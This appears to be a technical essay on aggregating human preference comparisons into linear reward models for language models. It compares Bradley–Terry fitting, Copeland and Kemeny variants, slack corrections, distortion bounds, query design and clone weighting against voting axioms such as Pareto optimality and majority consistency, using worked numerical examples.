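A small change in the weights breaks the tie. If the voter at 30 degrees has 34% of the weight and the other two have 33% each, the average voter points towards 30 degrees and the fit ranks P, Q, R, even though 66% of voters prefer R to P. But the fitted θ has a length of only about 0.025, so the model predicts that 51% of voters would choose P over R, when only 34% do. A developer who looks only at the ranking would not see how weak its support is.

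With two features, majority preferences can cycle only if the voters span at least half the circle. If they all fit within an arc of less than 180 degrees, the line of ties for any comparison crosses the arc at most once, and voters on the same side of the crossing prefer the same option. With an odd number of equally weighted voters, the middle voter by angle is then always on the winning side, so that voter's ranking is the majority's ranking.

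A third feature removes this guarantee. None of the voters (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) dislikes any feature, but their majority preferences form a cycle over the candidates (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). The average voter gives each of these candidates the same reward.

### Populations in which the average and the majority agree

*Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) gives a condition that prevents cycles with any number of features. It applies to *intermediate* preferences, meaning that if two voters agree on a pair, every voter between them agrees too. Linear voters have this property because a voter whose vector is a weighted average of two others' vectors shares any preference those two voters have in common.

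Demange (2011) recounts the theorem in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*. It requires a "total" median, a voter vector m such that every hyperplane through m splits the population in half. The majority's ranking is then m's ranking, because whenever m prefers a direction x, so that ⟨m, x⟩ is positive, at least half of all voters prefer it too. The voters v with ⟨v, x⟩ = ⟨m, x⟩ form a hyperplane through m, and half the population is on the side where ⟨v, x⟩ is even larger.

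A population that is symmetric around its mean meets the condition, with the mean as the total median. For example, if the voter vectors follow a normal distribution, the average voter and the majority agree on every comparison.

Few real populations are that symmetric. Demange points out that with several dimensions the requirements are so strong that they will most likely fail, and that a change in a single voter's preferences typically brings the cycles back. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, give a related strict condition for a candidate to survive a majority vote against every alternative. Each voter has a direction in which they would most like to move from that candidate's position, and for every cone of directions, as many voters must want to move into it as into the opposite cone. A linear voter wants to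 move along their own vector wherever the candidate is, so if candidates can be anywhere in the space, an unbeatable one exists only when the electorate is perfectly balanced and every vote is a tie.

Scaling voters to length one makes symmetry around the mean even harder to achieve, because the vectors then lie on a sphere and their mean lies inside it. But a different symmetry is enough to ensure that no majority opposes the average voter. Suppose every voter v is within 90 degrees of an axis a and is paired with a voter v′, its mirror image across a. Then v + v′ is a positive multiple of a, so the average voter points along a. If the average voter prefers x, then ⟨v, x⟩ + ⟨v′, x⟩ is positive, so at least one voter in each pair prefers x too.

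### How large a majority can oppose the mean?

Without any symmetry, the average voter can support a move that almost all voters oppose. Suppose 10% of voters are at 0 degrees and 90% are at 95 degrees. If the move is in the direction of 0 degrees, the 10% gain 1 each and the 90% lose about 0.087 each. The average gain is 0.1 − 0.078 = 0.022, so the average voter supports the move.

Economists have found a much better limit for populations without separate clusters. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that cycles disappear if a proposal needs 64% of the vote to pass and voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, then gave conditions under which the mean voter's favourite outcome can't lose under that rule. One sufficient condition is that the voter vectors have a *log-concave* density, meaning that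 its logarithm is concave. Normal distributions and even spreads over convex regions are log-concave, but distributions with two separate clusters are not. The exact limit under this condition is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

For linear voters the limit has a short proof. Take a direction x that the mean voter prefers, and let Y = ⟨v, x⟩ be the reward gap for a randomly chosen voter. Its mean, μ, is positive. By a theorem of Prékopa, Y also has a log-concave density. Let G(y) be the share of voters whose gap is at least y. Then log G is concave too, and Jensen's inequality gives

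log G(μ) ≥ mean of log G(Y) = −1.

The last step holds because G(Y) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its logarithm has mean −1. Therefore G(μ) is at least 1/e. At least 36.8% of voters have a gap of μ or more and so prefer x, and at most 63.2% oppose it.

This proof doesn't cover the average voter that a uniform dataset produces, because vectors of length one lie on a sphere and have no density in the surrounding space. Rescaling the vectors wouldn't change the voters' rankings and might give a log-concave density, but the limit would then apply to the mean of the rescaled vectors, which may point in a different direction.

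For example, suppose the voter vectors are spread evenly over the triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1). This density is log-concave. The mean vector is at an angle of 5.7 degrees, and the line from the origin through it cuts the triangle in half, so no majority opposes it. If we first scale every vector to length one, the mean moves to 13.2 degrees. About 70% of the voters are below that angle, and on some comparisons all of them oppose the average voter. The Bradley–Terry fit to uniform data is also at 13.2 degrees, so the share of voters opposing it can exceed the 63.2% limit even though the original density is log-concave.

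The units of the features matter here too. Suppose the developer's comparisons are uniform only after multiplying their first coordinate by ten. In the rescaled coordinates, the voters fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is symmetric about the 45-degree line, so the average voter and the majority agree. Converting the fit back to the original features gives (10, 1), at 5.7 degrees. Unlike the fit at 13.2 degrees, it never contradicts a majority.

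## Which other aggregation rules work with linear rewards?

The Bradley–Terry fit violates Pareto optimality (PO) on some datasets, and it can violate pairwise majority consistency (PMC) even on uniform data. A developer who can't control which comparisons people make can still change the rule that combines them. But the output must be a single vector θ, and several rules that work well in ordinary voting fail under this requirement.

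### Counting only who wins each pair

One simple change is to ignore the size of each majority. Ge and colleagues define a majority-based loss with one penalty per pair:

Σ ℓ(r(b) − r(a)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which a majority prefers a to b. A 60–40 split then counts as much as a unanimous vote, and the 40% don't enter the sum at all.

By their Theorem 3.6, this rule satisfies PMC if ℓ never decreases and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. If some θ agrees with every majority, scaling it up pushes every penalty towards its lowest possible value. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the penalty on that pair is at least ℓ(0). In the six-candidate example, the rule therefore returns the majority's ranking, which correctly places c′ above c.

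PO still fails on other datasets. Theorem 3.7 proves this for every rule that uses only the direction of each majority and outputs a feasible ranking. The published proof has nine candidates and four features, but the same voters also work with five candidates and three features. Put four candidates at the corners of a tetrahedron, E = (1, 1, 1), F = (1, −1, −1), G = (−1, 1, −1) and H = (−1, −1, 1), and a fifth, M, at their mean, (0, 0, 0). Suppose the majorities are as follows:

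- M beats everyone.
- E beats F and G.
- F beats G and H.
- G beats H.
- H beats E.

No linear reward can rank M first, because M is the average of the others. So the rule must place at least one corner above M. Whichever corner it is, five linear voters can produce exactly these majorities while all preferring M to that corner.

| Corner placed above M | Rankings of five voters who all prefer M to it |
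|---|---|
| E | FMEGH, GMEFH, GMFHE, HMEFG (two voters) |
| F | EMFGH (two voters), GMFHE (two voters), HMEFG |
| G | EMFGH (two voters), FMGHE (two voters), HMEFG |
| H | EMFGH (two voters), FMHEG (two voters), GMHEF |

The rule can't distinguish these four electorates, so it gives them all the same ranking, which reverses a unanimous preference in at least one of them.

In ordinary voting, a rule can satisfy PO with the same information. Copeland's rule, for example, gives each candidate one point for every other candidate it beats by a majority. If everyone prefers a to b, a beats every candidate that b beats and also beats b. So a has at least one more point than b and ranks higher. With the five candidates above, Copeland's rule puts M first. The linear rule can't put M first, and it needs information about which majorities are unanimous to choose a safe alternative.

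### Filling the ranking one position at a time

Ge and colleagues supply this information in a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to PO*. The rule fills the ranking from the top, trying the remaining candidates for each position in order of Copeland score. It accepts the first candidate for which some θ produces the ranking so far, ranks that candidate next, and respects every unanimous preference. The feasibility linear program described earlier can check all three conditions.

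Take the electorate in the first row of the table. M has 4 points, E and F have 2 each, and G and H have 1 each. The only unanimous preference is for M over E. If we break ties alphabetically, the rule proceeds as follows:

| Position | Candidates tried |
|---|---|
| 1 | M fails because it is the average of the others. E fails because everyone prefers M to E. F is feasible. |
| 2 | M is feasible. |
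| 3 | E is feasible. |
| 4 | G is feasible. |
| 5 | H is the only candidate left. |

The result is F, M, E, G, H, which the vector (2.5, −1.5, −2) produces. Without the PO condition, the rule would have put E first. The choice of F is still debatable, because only one of the five voters prefers F to M, while two prefer G to M and another two prefer H to M. F comes first because it narrowly beats both G and H, and a Copeland score doesn't depend on the margin of a win.

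Ge and colleagues prove four properties of this rule:

- It satisfies PO, because the linear programs enforce it.
- It satisfies PMC. When a feasible ranking agrees with every majority, it is also the Copeland ranking, so each candidate passes its test in turn.
- It satisfies *majority consistency*, which means that a candidate whom most voters rank first also comes first in the output. Such a candidate has the highest Copeland score. At least one voter's own ranking puts it first, and that ranking is feasible and respects every unanimous preference.
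- It satisfies *winner monotonicity*, which means that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up. The move can't raise anyone else's Copeland score. It can create new unanimous preferences only in the winner's favour, so any candidate that failed the test for first place before still fails it.

The rule lacks *separability*, meaning two electorates can produce the same ranking separately but a different one when their votes are pooled. In one example with seven candidates, both electorates rank a first and b second, but the pooled electorate ranks b first.

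The rule also requires a lot of computation. With m candidates, it may need to solve m(m + 1)/2 linear programs, or about two million for 2,000 candidates, and each program includes every unanimous preference as a constraint.

The guarantees assume that every voter is linear. Nasipuri and colleagues object that nobody can test this assumption without collecting complete rankings. If it is false, there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous preferences, in which case the rule returns nothing. This happens, for example, if all voters rank three candidates, located at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, in the order 1, 0, 2. A single voter with a feasible ranking prevents this, because that ranking respects all the unanimous preferences. Majority consistency also requires at least one voter with a feasible ranking to put the majority's favourite first.

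The rule needs only the majorities and the unanimous preferences as input, not complete rankings. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample. That is reasonable for majorities, but everyone in a sample can agree even when the whole population doesn't.

Rawat also tested this rule in the six-candidate simulation described earlier. Unlike the Bradley–Terry fit, leximax Copeland subject to PO never violated PO, and it satisfied PMC in every run with at least 100 comparisons per pair.

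The result for PO is less impressive than it looks, because the rule presumably got the unanimous preference for c′ over c from the known voter vectors. At the simulation's noise level, voters from either group would choose c′ over c only about 62% of the time, so the sample couldn't have shown that the preference was unanimous. The minority also gained nothing at the top of the ranking, since both rules usually put candidate a first and the minority's reward for a is −2, its lowest for any candidate.

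### Kemeny's rule with a restricted output

Ge and colleagues adapt Kemeny's rule by choosing the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements. This *linear Kemeny rule* satisfies PMC and is separable, because the disagreements of two electorates add up. In ordinary voting, Kemeny's rule also satisfies PO, but the linear version doesn't.

The counterexample has seven features, 20 candidates and six voters. The candidates form groups, and the ranking within each group depends on which of two features has the larger weight. The first group tests whether feature 1 outweighs feature 2, the next whether feature 2 outweighs feature 3, and so on, until the last tests whether feature 7 outweighs feature 1. These tests form a cycle, so no set of weights can pass all seven.

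All six voters pass the first test, and each voter fails a different one of the other six tests. The first group has only two candidates, so it contributes one pair. Every other group has three candidates on a line, so a voter who fails its test reverses three pairs.

| Test that the group's reward fails | Disagreements on the first pair | Disagreements in the other six groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
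| The first, which all six voters pass | 6 | 18 | 24 |
| Any one of the others | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The rule therefore fails the first test and reverses a unanimous preference. It also violates majority consistency, because all six voters rank candidate 1 first but the rule ranks candidate 2 first.

Minimising disagreements satisfies PO on uniform data, but in this example one test appears once and the others three times each. A developer could add the unanimous preferences as constraints, as in the Copeland version, but Ge and colleagues show that the rule then loses separability. Kemeny's rule is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

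### Losses that imitate voting rules

Developers usually train reward models by gradient descent, which changes θ in small steps that lower a smooth loss. Counting disagreements doesn't give a smooth loss, because the count stays constant until a pair flips. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, replace the count with a smooth approximation. Their Soft Kemeny loss is

ℓ(t) = σ(t/τ),

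where t is again the reward of the rejected option minus that of the chosen one, and τ is a small positive number. The penalty is close to 0 when the reward agrees with the voter and close to 1 when it disagrees. With τ = 0.1, being wrong by one point costs about as much as being wrong by ten. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the same two errors cost 1.31 and 10.

As τ shrinks to zero, the total approaches the number of disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the best rewards then approach Kemeny's rule, restricted to the rankings that the model can produce. For a linear model this is the linear Kemeny rule, which fails PO. Their summary table lists linear Kemeny and rules based only on majorities as satisfying PO, but both entries are wrong when the output must be linear.

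They also propose a Soft Copeland loss. If g is the reward gap in favour of the chosen option, the loss is

−tanh(β(σ(g/τ) − ½)) + (λ/2)g².

The first term levels off at −1 or 1 when β is large, and the second keeps the gaps finite. Despite its name, this loss also leads to Kemeny's rule. When λ is small, minimising the loss amounts to minimising the number of disagreements. Suppose a share q of voters prefers a to b. The average of the first term is close to −(2q − 1) if the reward ranks a above b, and close to 2q − 1 if it ranks b above a. A pair on which 90% agree therefore counts four times as much as a pair on which 60% agree, whereas Copeland's rule would count them equally.

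The experiments used simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, each with its own free reward. When one option beat all the others head to head, soft Kemeny always ranked it first, while the Bradley–Terry loss often didn't. Since the options had no features, the tests don't show how soft Kemeny behaves with linear rewards. It may also be harder to train with, because its loss isn't convex. The slope of σ(t/τ) is almost zero when the rewards strongly favor the wrong option in a pair, so gradient descent may leave that pair uncorrected.

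### Correcting each candidate's reward

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear. They add a correction ε to each candidate's reward, which they call *slack*:

r(c) = ⟨θ, c⟩ + ε_c.

Large enough corrections make any ranking possible, so the method finds the θ and corrections that satisfy the axioms with the smallest total correction, Σ|ε_c|. For every unanimous or majority preference, the preferred candidate's reward must be higher by at least a small margin η. The entries of θ must lie between −1 and 1, because very large entries could make the corrections look negligible.

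If the majorities form cycles, the method sorts the candidates by their number of defeats and drops every majority preference that contradicts this order. It never drops a unanimous preference, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a has fewer defeats than b. The problem is a single linear program that always has a solution.

When everyone ranks the candidates at 0, 1 and 2 in the order 1, 0, 2, a margin of one gives θ = −0.5 and a correction of 1.5 for the candidate at 1. The candidates' rewards are then 0, 1 and −1 respectively, which matches the voters' ranking.

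But a new response has no correction, so the developer can deploy only θ. In this example, θ alone ranks the candidates 0, 1, 2, which reverses one of the three unanimous preferences.

Minimizing the total correction can reverse more pairs than necessary. Nasipuri and colleagues place four candidates at −3, −2, −1 and 60, and a single voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. The smallest total correction comes with a slightly negative θ, which reverses four of the six pairs, while any positive θ reverses only two. A positive θ would need a larger correction because it gives the candidate at 60 a very high reward that has to be cancelled.

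A second version of the method therefore penalizes errors in the linear part. For each constraint, it measures how far ⟨θ, a − b⟩ falls short of the margin, then adds λ times the sum of these shortfalls to the objective. This sum is the majority-based loss from the start of this section, with the penalty max(0, η + t).

Because of the link to that loss, Theorem 3.7 applies to the deployed reward. The linear program receives a list of pairs that doesn't show which preferences are unanimous. If it also breaks cycles by counting defeats, θ depends only on the candidate vectors and the directions of the majorities. θ alone can't guarantee PO, although the corrected rewards always satisfy it.

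### The test on human rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on finding common ground in group deliberation. In each of 2,710 small elections, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The test used 500 questions and their 2,000 statements, each with an embedding of 768 numbers. The table gives the share of preferences that the linear part alone reversed.

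| Method | All unanimous and majority preferences | Unanimous preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest corrections | 1.59% | 0.65% |
| Corrections plus penalty for linear errors | 1.39% | 0.44% |
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% |

The percentages imply that about a quarter of the roughly 3,000 preferences were unanimous. The second version of the method therefore reversed about three unanimous preferences, and Bradley–Terry about seventeen.

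These errors are on the same pairs used for fitting. The paper doesn't report a test on held-out questions, so the results don't show which reward would work better on new responses. Performance on new responses is the reason for deploying only the linear part.

Low error on the fitted pairs is also easy to achieve with 768 features and only 500 questions. Cover's coin-toss formula, extended to separate questions with four responses each, implies that 768 features in general position have about an even chance of exactly reproducing random rankings for 400 questions.

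Results with fewer features support this concern. Nasipuri and colleagues compressed the embeddings of the same number of statements and repeated the comparison between the second version and Bradley–Terry:

| Features | All preferences reversed: slack method | All preferences reversed: Bradley–Terry | Unanimous preferences reversed: slack method | Unanimous preferences reversed: Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
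| 150 | 23.5% | 25.7% | 9.3% | 8.3% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 24.4% | 8.4% | 6.7% |
| 250 | 20.6% | 23.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% |
| 500 | 13.3% | 20.5% | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| 768 | 1.4% | 17.5% | 0.4% | 2.2% |

With 150 to 250 features, the slack method's overall advantage is only two or three percentage points. Bradley–Terry also reverses fewer unanimous preferences in every row except the last, probably because it uses all five votes on each pair. A 5–0 preference therefore influences its fit more than a 3–2 preference, while the slack method treats the two alike.

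The comparison may also have put Bradley–Terry at a disadvantage. Each entry of its θ was limited to between −1 and 1, as in the slack method, and its optimiser ran for at most 100 steps. The slack method needs reward gaps of only 0.00001, so the limit hardly affects it. The Bradley–Terry loss is often lowest at much larger gaps, which the limit may have prevented.

### How much welfare can a rule lose?

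We can also judge a rule by the total reward its chosen candidate gives the voters. Rankings omit the size of each reward, so a rule that uses only rankings can choose badly. Suppose the candidates are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the voters are (0.51, 0.49) and (0, 1). Each candidate gets one vote, but the first gives a total reward of 0.51 and the second gives 1.49. A rule that picks the first candidate therefore achieves only about a third of the best possible total. If the voters are instead (1, 0) and (0.49, 0.51), the rankings are the same but the totals are swapped, so a rule that picks the second candidate does just as badly.

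The *distortion* of a rule is the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total reward to that of the rule's choice, over all electorates and all voter vectors consistent with their rankings. A lottery over candidates can reduce distortion. In the example, tossing a coin gives an expected total of 1, so the ratio falls from nearly 3 to about 1.5.

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, bound the distortion in terms of the number of features d. These bounds apply to choosing one candidate and don't require a linear ranking of the rest. They rest on three assumptions:

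- No voter or candidate vector has a negative entry.
- The entries of every vector add up to one.
- Every voter vector is a weighted average of candidate vectors.

The second assumption prevents one voter with an enormous reward from outweighing everyone else. The third guarantees that every voter likes some candidate reasonably well.

| What the rule knows | Lottery | Choice without randomness |
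|---|---|---|
| Rankings and candidate vectors | order √d, which is the best possible | at most order d³ for their rule, at least order d² for any rule |
| Rankings only | at most order d | no bound in terms of d known |

For each feature, the rule without randomness shortlists the candidate with the highest score, which gives at most d candidates. It then picks the shortlisted candidate whom the most voters prefer to the rest.

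The proof of the bound is short. The entries of a voter's vector add up to one, so the largest is at least 1/d. Since the voter's vector is an average of candidate vectors, some candidate also scores at least 1/d on that feature, and so does the candidate shortlisted for it. The voter's reward for the shortlisted candidate is therefore at least 1/d². With n voters, the winner gets at least n/d votes, so its total reward is at least n/d³. No candidate's total can exceed n, so the ratio is at most d³.

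The best lottery uses each of two methods half the time. The first draws from a mix of candidates chosen so that the expected total reward is at least n/d, whatever the voters' preferences. The second draws a random committee of about √d candidates, then picks one member at random. It draws the committee so that, for any outside candidate, on average at most n/√d voters prefer that candidate to every member. So most voters like someone on the committee at least as much as the best candidate overall. The first method compensates for the loss from the remaining voters, and the combined distortion is at most 2√d.

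These bounds don't depend on the number of candidates, so adding many near-copies of a response can't weaken them. Earlier bounds, which assume each voter's rewards add up to one, get weaker as the number of candidates grows. That is a serious problem when the candidates are all possible responses to a prompt. But these guarantees are still weak for large embeddings. With 768 features, 2√d is about 55, so the lottery's guarantee is less than 2% of the best possible total. Embeddings also usually have negative entries, which the assumptions exclude.

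The worst case may be far from a developer's actual electorate, so Ge and colleagues also compute the best choice for a given set of rankings. The total reward depends only on the average voter, and the rankings limit where the average voter can be. Linear programs can find the candidate or lottery with the smallest possible ratio over that region.

They tested this method on film ratings from 100 people and on a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. In both, it had lower distortion than the standard rules. Distortion also fell as the number of features, d, rose, although the theoretical bounds rise with d.

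The bounds assume that the rule has to use whatever rankings the voters provide, even if rankings of the candidates give little information about how strongly voters prefer one feature to another. But Ge and colleagues show in their work on few queries that if a developer can choose the comparisons and has many voters, one comparison per voter is enough to find the candidate with the highest total reward.

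## Which comparisons should voters be asked to make, and how many?

Ge and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who can survey many people but can ask each one very little. For each new voter, the developer picks a direction x uniformly at random, finds two candidates whose difference vector points that way, and asks whether the voter prefers the second to the first.

The developer estimates the average voter by adding up the directions that got a yes, then dividing by the number of voters and by the constant c_d from the section on the average voter. This works because the directions a voter accepts average out to c_d times that voter's own vector.

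Suppose, for example, that two thirds of voters are at (1, 0) and one third at (0, 1), and that the developer asks about only four directions, equally often.

| Direction | Share saying yes |
|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 100% |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 67% |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 33% |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0% |

Weighting each direction by its share and averaging gives (0.24, 0.12). Dividing by c₂ = 0.318 gives (0.74, 0.37). The true average voter is (0.67, 0.33), so the estimate points in the right direction but is 11% too long, because four directions only roughly approximate a circle.

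### How many voters that takes

Ge and colleagues show that on the order of (d/ε²) log(1/δ) voters are enough to get within ε of the average voter with probability 1 − δ. The candidate that looks best then has an average reward within 2εB of the highest possible, where B is the length of the longest candidate vector.

With 768 features, a typical error of 0.1 takes about 240,000 voters. Counting each "no" as a "yes" to the opposite direction halves this to 120,000. That many voters are needed for accuracy on every possible candidate at once. For a single candidate of length one, the standard error of its average reward is about 1.25/√T with T voters, regardless of the number of features, so 10,000 voters give a standard error of 0.0125.

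These numbers are for voters who never make mistakes. Ge and colleagues prove that the average voter can still be identified when answers are noisy, but the constant is smaller, and much smaller in high dimensions. With 768 features, a voter's reward gap on a random difference vector of length one is typically only 0.036, so under the Bradley–Terry model the voter picks the option they prefer 51% of the time. Reaching an error of 0.1 would then take about 240 million voters. Longer difference vectors widen the gaps, which makes the answers more reliable.

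### What a second answer adds

One answer per voter doesn't show how much voters differ. As explained in the section on the average voter, if half the voters are at v and half at −v, they split evenly on every comparison, whatever v is.

With two features, we can see the cause by turning the direction of the question slightly. Only voters on the line of ties change their answers. Those at one end of the line switch to yes, and those at the other switch to no. The change in the share of yes answers therefore depends only on how many more voters are at one end than the other.

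The problem goes away if there is some direction that every voter prefers. Then no two voters are opposite, so one end of the line is always empty and the shares determine the whole distribution. The same holds with more features, because Ge and colleagues show that single answers identify the mean of every function that changes sign when the voter vector is reversed. Pareto optimality (PO) over all directions requires something only when all voters prefer some direction, so in principle one answer per voter is enough whenever PO applies.

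In other cases, the developer needs two answers from the same voter. Take the comparisons (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). If the electorate is split evenly between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each voter gives the same answer to both. If it is split evenly between (0, 1) and (0, −1), each voter says yes to one and no to the other. Each comparison on its own comes out 50–50 in both electorates, so the developer can tell them apart only by keeping each voter's two answers together, which doesn't require knowing who the voters are.

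The estimator is similar to the previous one. It assigns the matrix of products xᵢyⱼ to each voter who says yes to both x and y, and the zero matrix to every other voter, then averages these matrices and divides by c_d². The result estimates the *second moment*, the matrix of mean products of voters' weights, which can be used to compute the variance of voters' rewards for any candidate. Two answers per voter also identify every higher moment, and so the entire distribution of voters, because one answer is enough for the odd powers of the weights and an even power is a product of two odd ones.

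Identifying something in principle can be far from estimating it, as the sample sizes show.

| Quantity | Answers per voter | Sufficient number of voters, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average voter | 1 | (d/ε²) log(1/δ) |
| Second moment | 2 | (d/ε²) log(d/δ) |
| Third moment | 3 | (d²/ε²) log(d/δ) |
| kth moment | 2 | (k(d + 1)^(3k+2)/ε²) log(d/δ) |

The second moment requires only slightly more voters than the average. The bound in the last row is much larger, at roughly 10¹² voters for the third moment with ten features, before dividing by ε². This bound is loose for odd moments such as the third, where the proof needs fewer voters by a factor of d + 1.

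A single *graded* answer can replace the two ordinary ones. The developer asks whether the voter strongly prefers the second candidate, meaning that ⟨v, x⟩ is at least some threshold τ between 0 and 1. If half the voters are at v and half at −v, half of them say yes when x is close to v and none do when x is perpendicular to it, so the developer can detect the split. Ge and colleagues prove that this method identifies the whole distribution for almost every τ, with isolated exceptions. With three features, for instance, answers at τ = 0.447 don't determine the third moment. Estimates get worse near such thresholds, so Ge and colleagues give no sample size.

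I would be wary of relying on the graded version. 

With 768 features, a voter's gap reaches even 0.1 on only about 0.3% of random comparisons, so nearly every answer would be "no". The difference vectors must also have length exactly one, and everyone must mean the same thing by "strongly".

### Choosing with the spread in view

Once the developer knows the variance, they can account for inequality when choosing a candidate. Ge and colleagues define *risk-adjusted welfare* as the average reward minus α times the standard deviation of the voters' rewards, where α is the weight given to inequality.

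This rule can elect the Centre party, which no linear reward could rank first. With the three voter vectors scaled to length one and α = 0.1, Centre scores 0, North −0.07, East −0.12 and South −0.27. The standard deviation isn't linear in the candidate vector, and it lowers the scores of the three outer parties because voters disagree about them.

But the same penalty can violate PO. Suppose 10% of voters are at (1, 0) and 90% are at about (0.01, 1). Everyone prefers candidate (1, 0) to candidate (0, 0). The average reward for (1, 0) is 0.109, but the standard deviation is 0.297, so with α = 0.5 it scores −0.04 and loses to (0, 0), which scores 0. A developer who wants both properties has to separately rule out candidates that every voter ranks below some other candidate.

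Accuracy is expensive too. The guaranteed error in risk-adjusted welfare is proportional to √ε, so halving it takes sixteen times as many voters.

*Nash welfare*, the average logarithm of the voters' rewards, also favours equality and requires all rewards to be positive. Ge and colleagues approximate the logarithm by a polynomial, whose average depends only on the moments. If no voter's reward is more than four times another's, the first two moments give Nash welfare to within 0.037.

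The developer may instead want a committee, which is a set of candidates where each voter cares only about their favourite. For the electorate split between v and −v, a committee with one candidate in each direction gives every voter a candidate they like. The general guarantee requires about 2Bd/ε moments, where B now bounds the voters' rewards. With 768 features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 15,000 moments, so for large embeddings the theorem proves only that the information exists.

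### Can every direction be asked about?

All of this assumes that for any direction, some pair of candidates differs in that direction. Ge and colleagues describe finding such pairs as an engineering challenge, and say that how to learn from a restricted set of comparisons is an open problem.

Real responses vary much more along some directions than others. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) measured how much of the variance in difference vectors a few named directions, such as "conciseness", could capture. It used random pairs from four collections and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. For language model responses, fifteen named directions captured 6.2% of the variance, which was 14.4% of what the best fifteen directions could capture. The best fifteen therefore capture about 43% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly across all dimensions, fifteen directions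 would capture 0.4%. The best ten directions capture 26% of the variance for moral dilemmas and 31% for films.

So a randomly chosen pair mostly differs along a few directions, and comparisons provide little information about the rest. This need not violate PO, because any unevenness that a linear change of coordinates can undo is harmless, as shown earlier, but it does limit precision. If responses vary a tenth as much along one feature as along another, the estimate of the first feature's weight is about ten times less accurate. That hardly matters for new responses that resemble the old ones, but it matters for a response that is unusual in that feature.

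A developer could also ignore most directions. Wojtowicz and colleagues asked people to make twenty choices each, far too few to fit 4,096 weights. Ten named directions predicted held-out choices better than ten random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The ten directions of greatest variance did about as well as the named ones for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. Under the bound for the average voter, going from 4,096 features to ten cuts the number of voters needed by a factor of about 400. However, the reward then ignores everything outside those ten features, which for language model responses was 94% of the variance.

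### Repairing a lopsided dataset

To repair a set of comparisons, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest first scaling the difference vectors to equal length, then looking for missing directions, then reweighting the comparisons and, if that fails, collecting more.

Scaling all fifteen difference vectors to length one corrects the six-candidate example, in which the fit ranked c above c′ although every voter prefers c′. The Bradley–Terry fit moves from (0.42, 0.09) to about (0.27, 1.14), which gives c′ a reward of 0.03 and c a reward of 0, and reproduces the majority's entire ranking. But the directions of the vectors are still lopsided, and the fit can still fail. If c′ is moved from (−0.1, 0.05) to (−0.1, 0.01), with the majority at (1, 11), everyone still prefers c′ to c, but the scaled fit again ranks c above c′.

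Hollender and Kraiczy propose looking for missing directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies PCA to embeddings of preference data and treats each resulting direction as a possible preference. PCA can reveal an imbalance in the comparisons but can't rule one out. Suppose all comparisons point along (1, 0), (0, 1) or their opposites, equally often. PCA finds the same variance in every direction, but voters at 10 and 20 degrees answer all of these comparisons identically, and the best reward of any given length is at 45 degrees, outside the range that PO allows.

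Reweighting, which counts comparisons in rare directions more heavily, wastes most of the data when there are many features. Suppose difference vectors are normally distributed with 100 independent features, half of which have twice the standard deviation of the other half. Weighting the comparisons to make their directions uniform reduces the effective sample to less than 1/70,000 of the original, because a few comparisons get enormous weights. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation makes the directions uniform without discarding any data. Reweighting is better kept for irregularities that rescaling cannot fix, such as clusters.

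### Weighting near-copies

Near-duplicate responses are one such irregularity. Procaccia and colleagues weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. In a unit square with responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of (1, 1) at (0.9, 1) gives the pair a combined weight of 0.42 and changes the other two weights only slightly. They then multiply each comparison's term in the Bradley–Terry loss by the weights of both its responses. They prove that with these weights, adding a close enough copy barely changes any reward, which isn't true of the standard fit.

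Their test used a language model both to write descriptions of Paris and to play three types of annotator:

| Share of annotators | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| 40% | romance, art, food |
| 30% | food, romance, art |
| 30% | art, food, romance |

One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions about these topics. The other also had 1,000 comparisons but added descriptions about restaurants, which are near-copies of those about food. The standard fit ranked romance first on the first dataset and art first on the second, while the weighted fit hardly changed.

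The Borda count explains the switch. Romance gets 70% of the vote against art and 40% against food, for a total of 1.1. Art gets 30% against romance and 70% against food, for a total of 1.0. Adding a copy of food gives romance another 0.4 and art another 0.7, so art moves ahead although nobody's opinion has changed.

Procaccia and colleagues don't claim to know how often this happens with real data. The weights also depend on which responses count as possible. The researchers used a 1,500-dimensional cube and acknowledge that it may contain many points that are not reasonable answers, though romance also stayed first when they used a narrower space.

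This weighting doesn't restore PO for linear rewards. In the six-candidate example, the only evidence of the shared preference is the comparison between c and its near-copy c′. Clone weights give both responses small weights, so that comparison counts for less and the fit stays close to the one for a, b and c alone. That fit has a positive weight on the first feature, so it still ranks c above c′ when δ is small enough. Scaling to equal length instead makes close pairs count more. Which is right depends on the pair and can't be determined from distance in the embedding. Two descriptions that differ by a synonym should count less, while a working program and a copy with one bug should count more.

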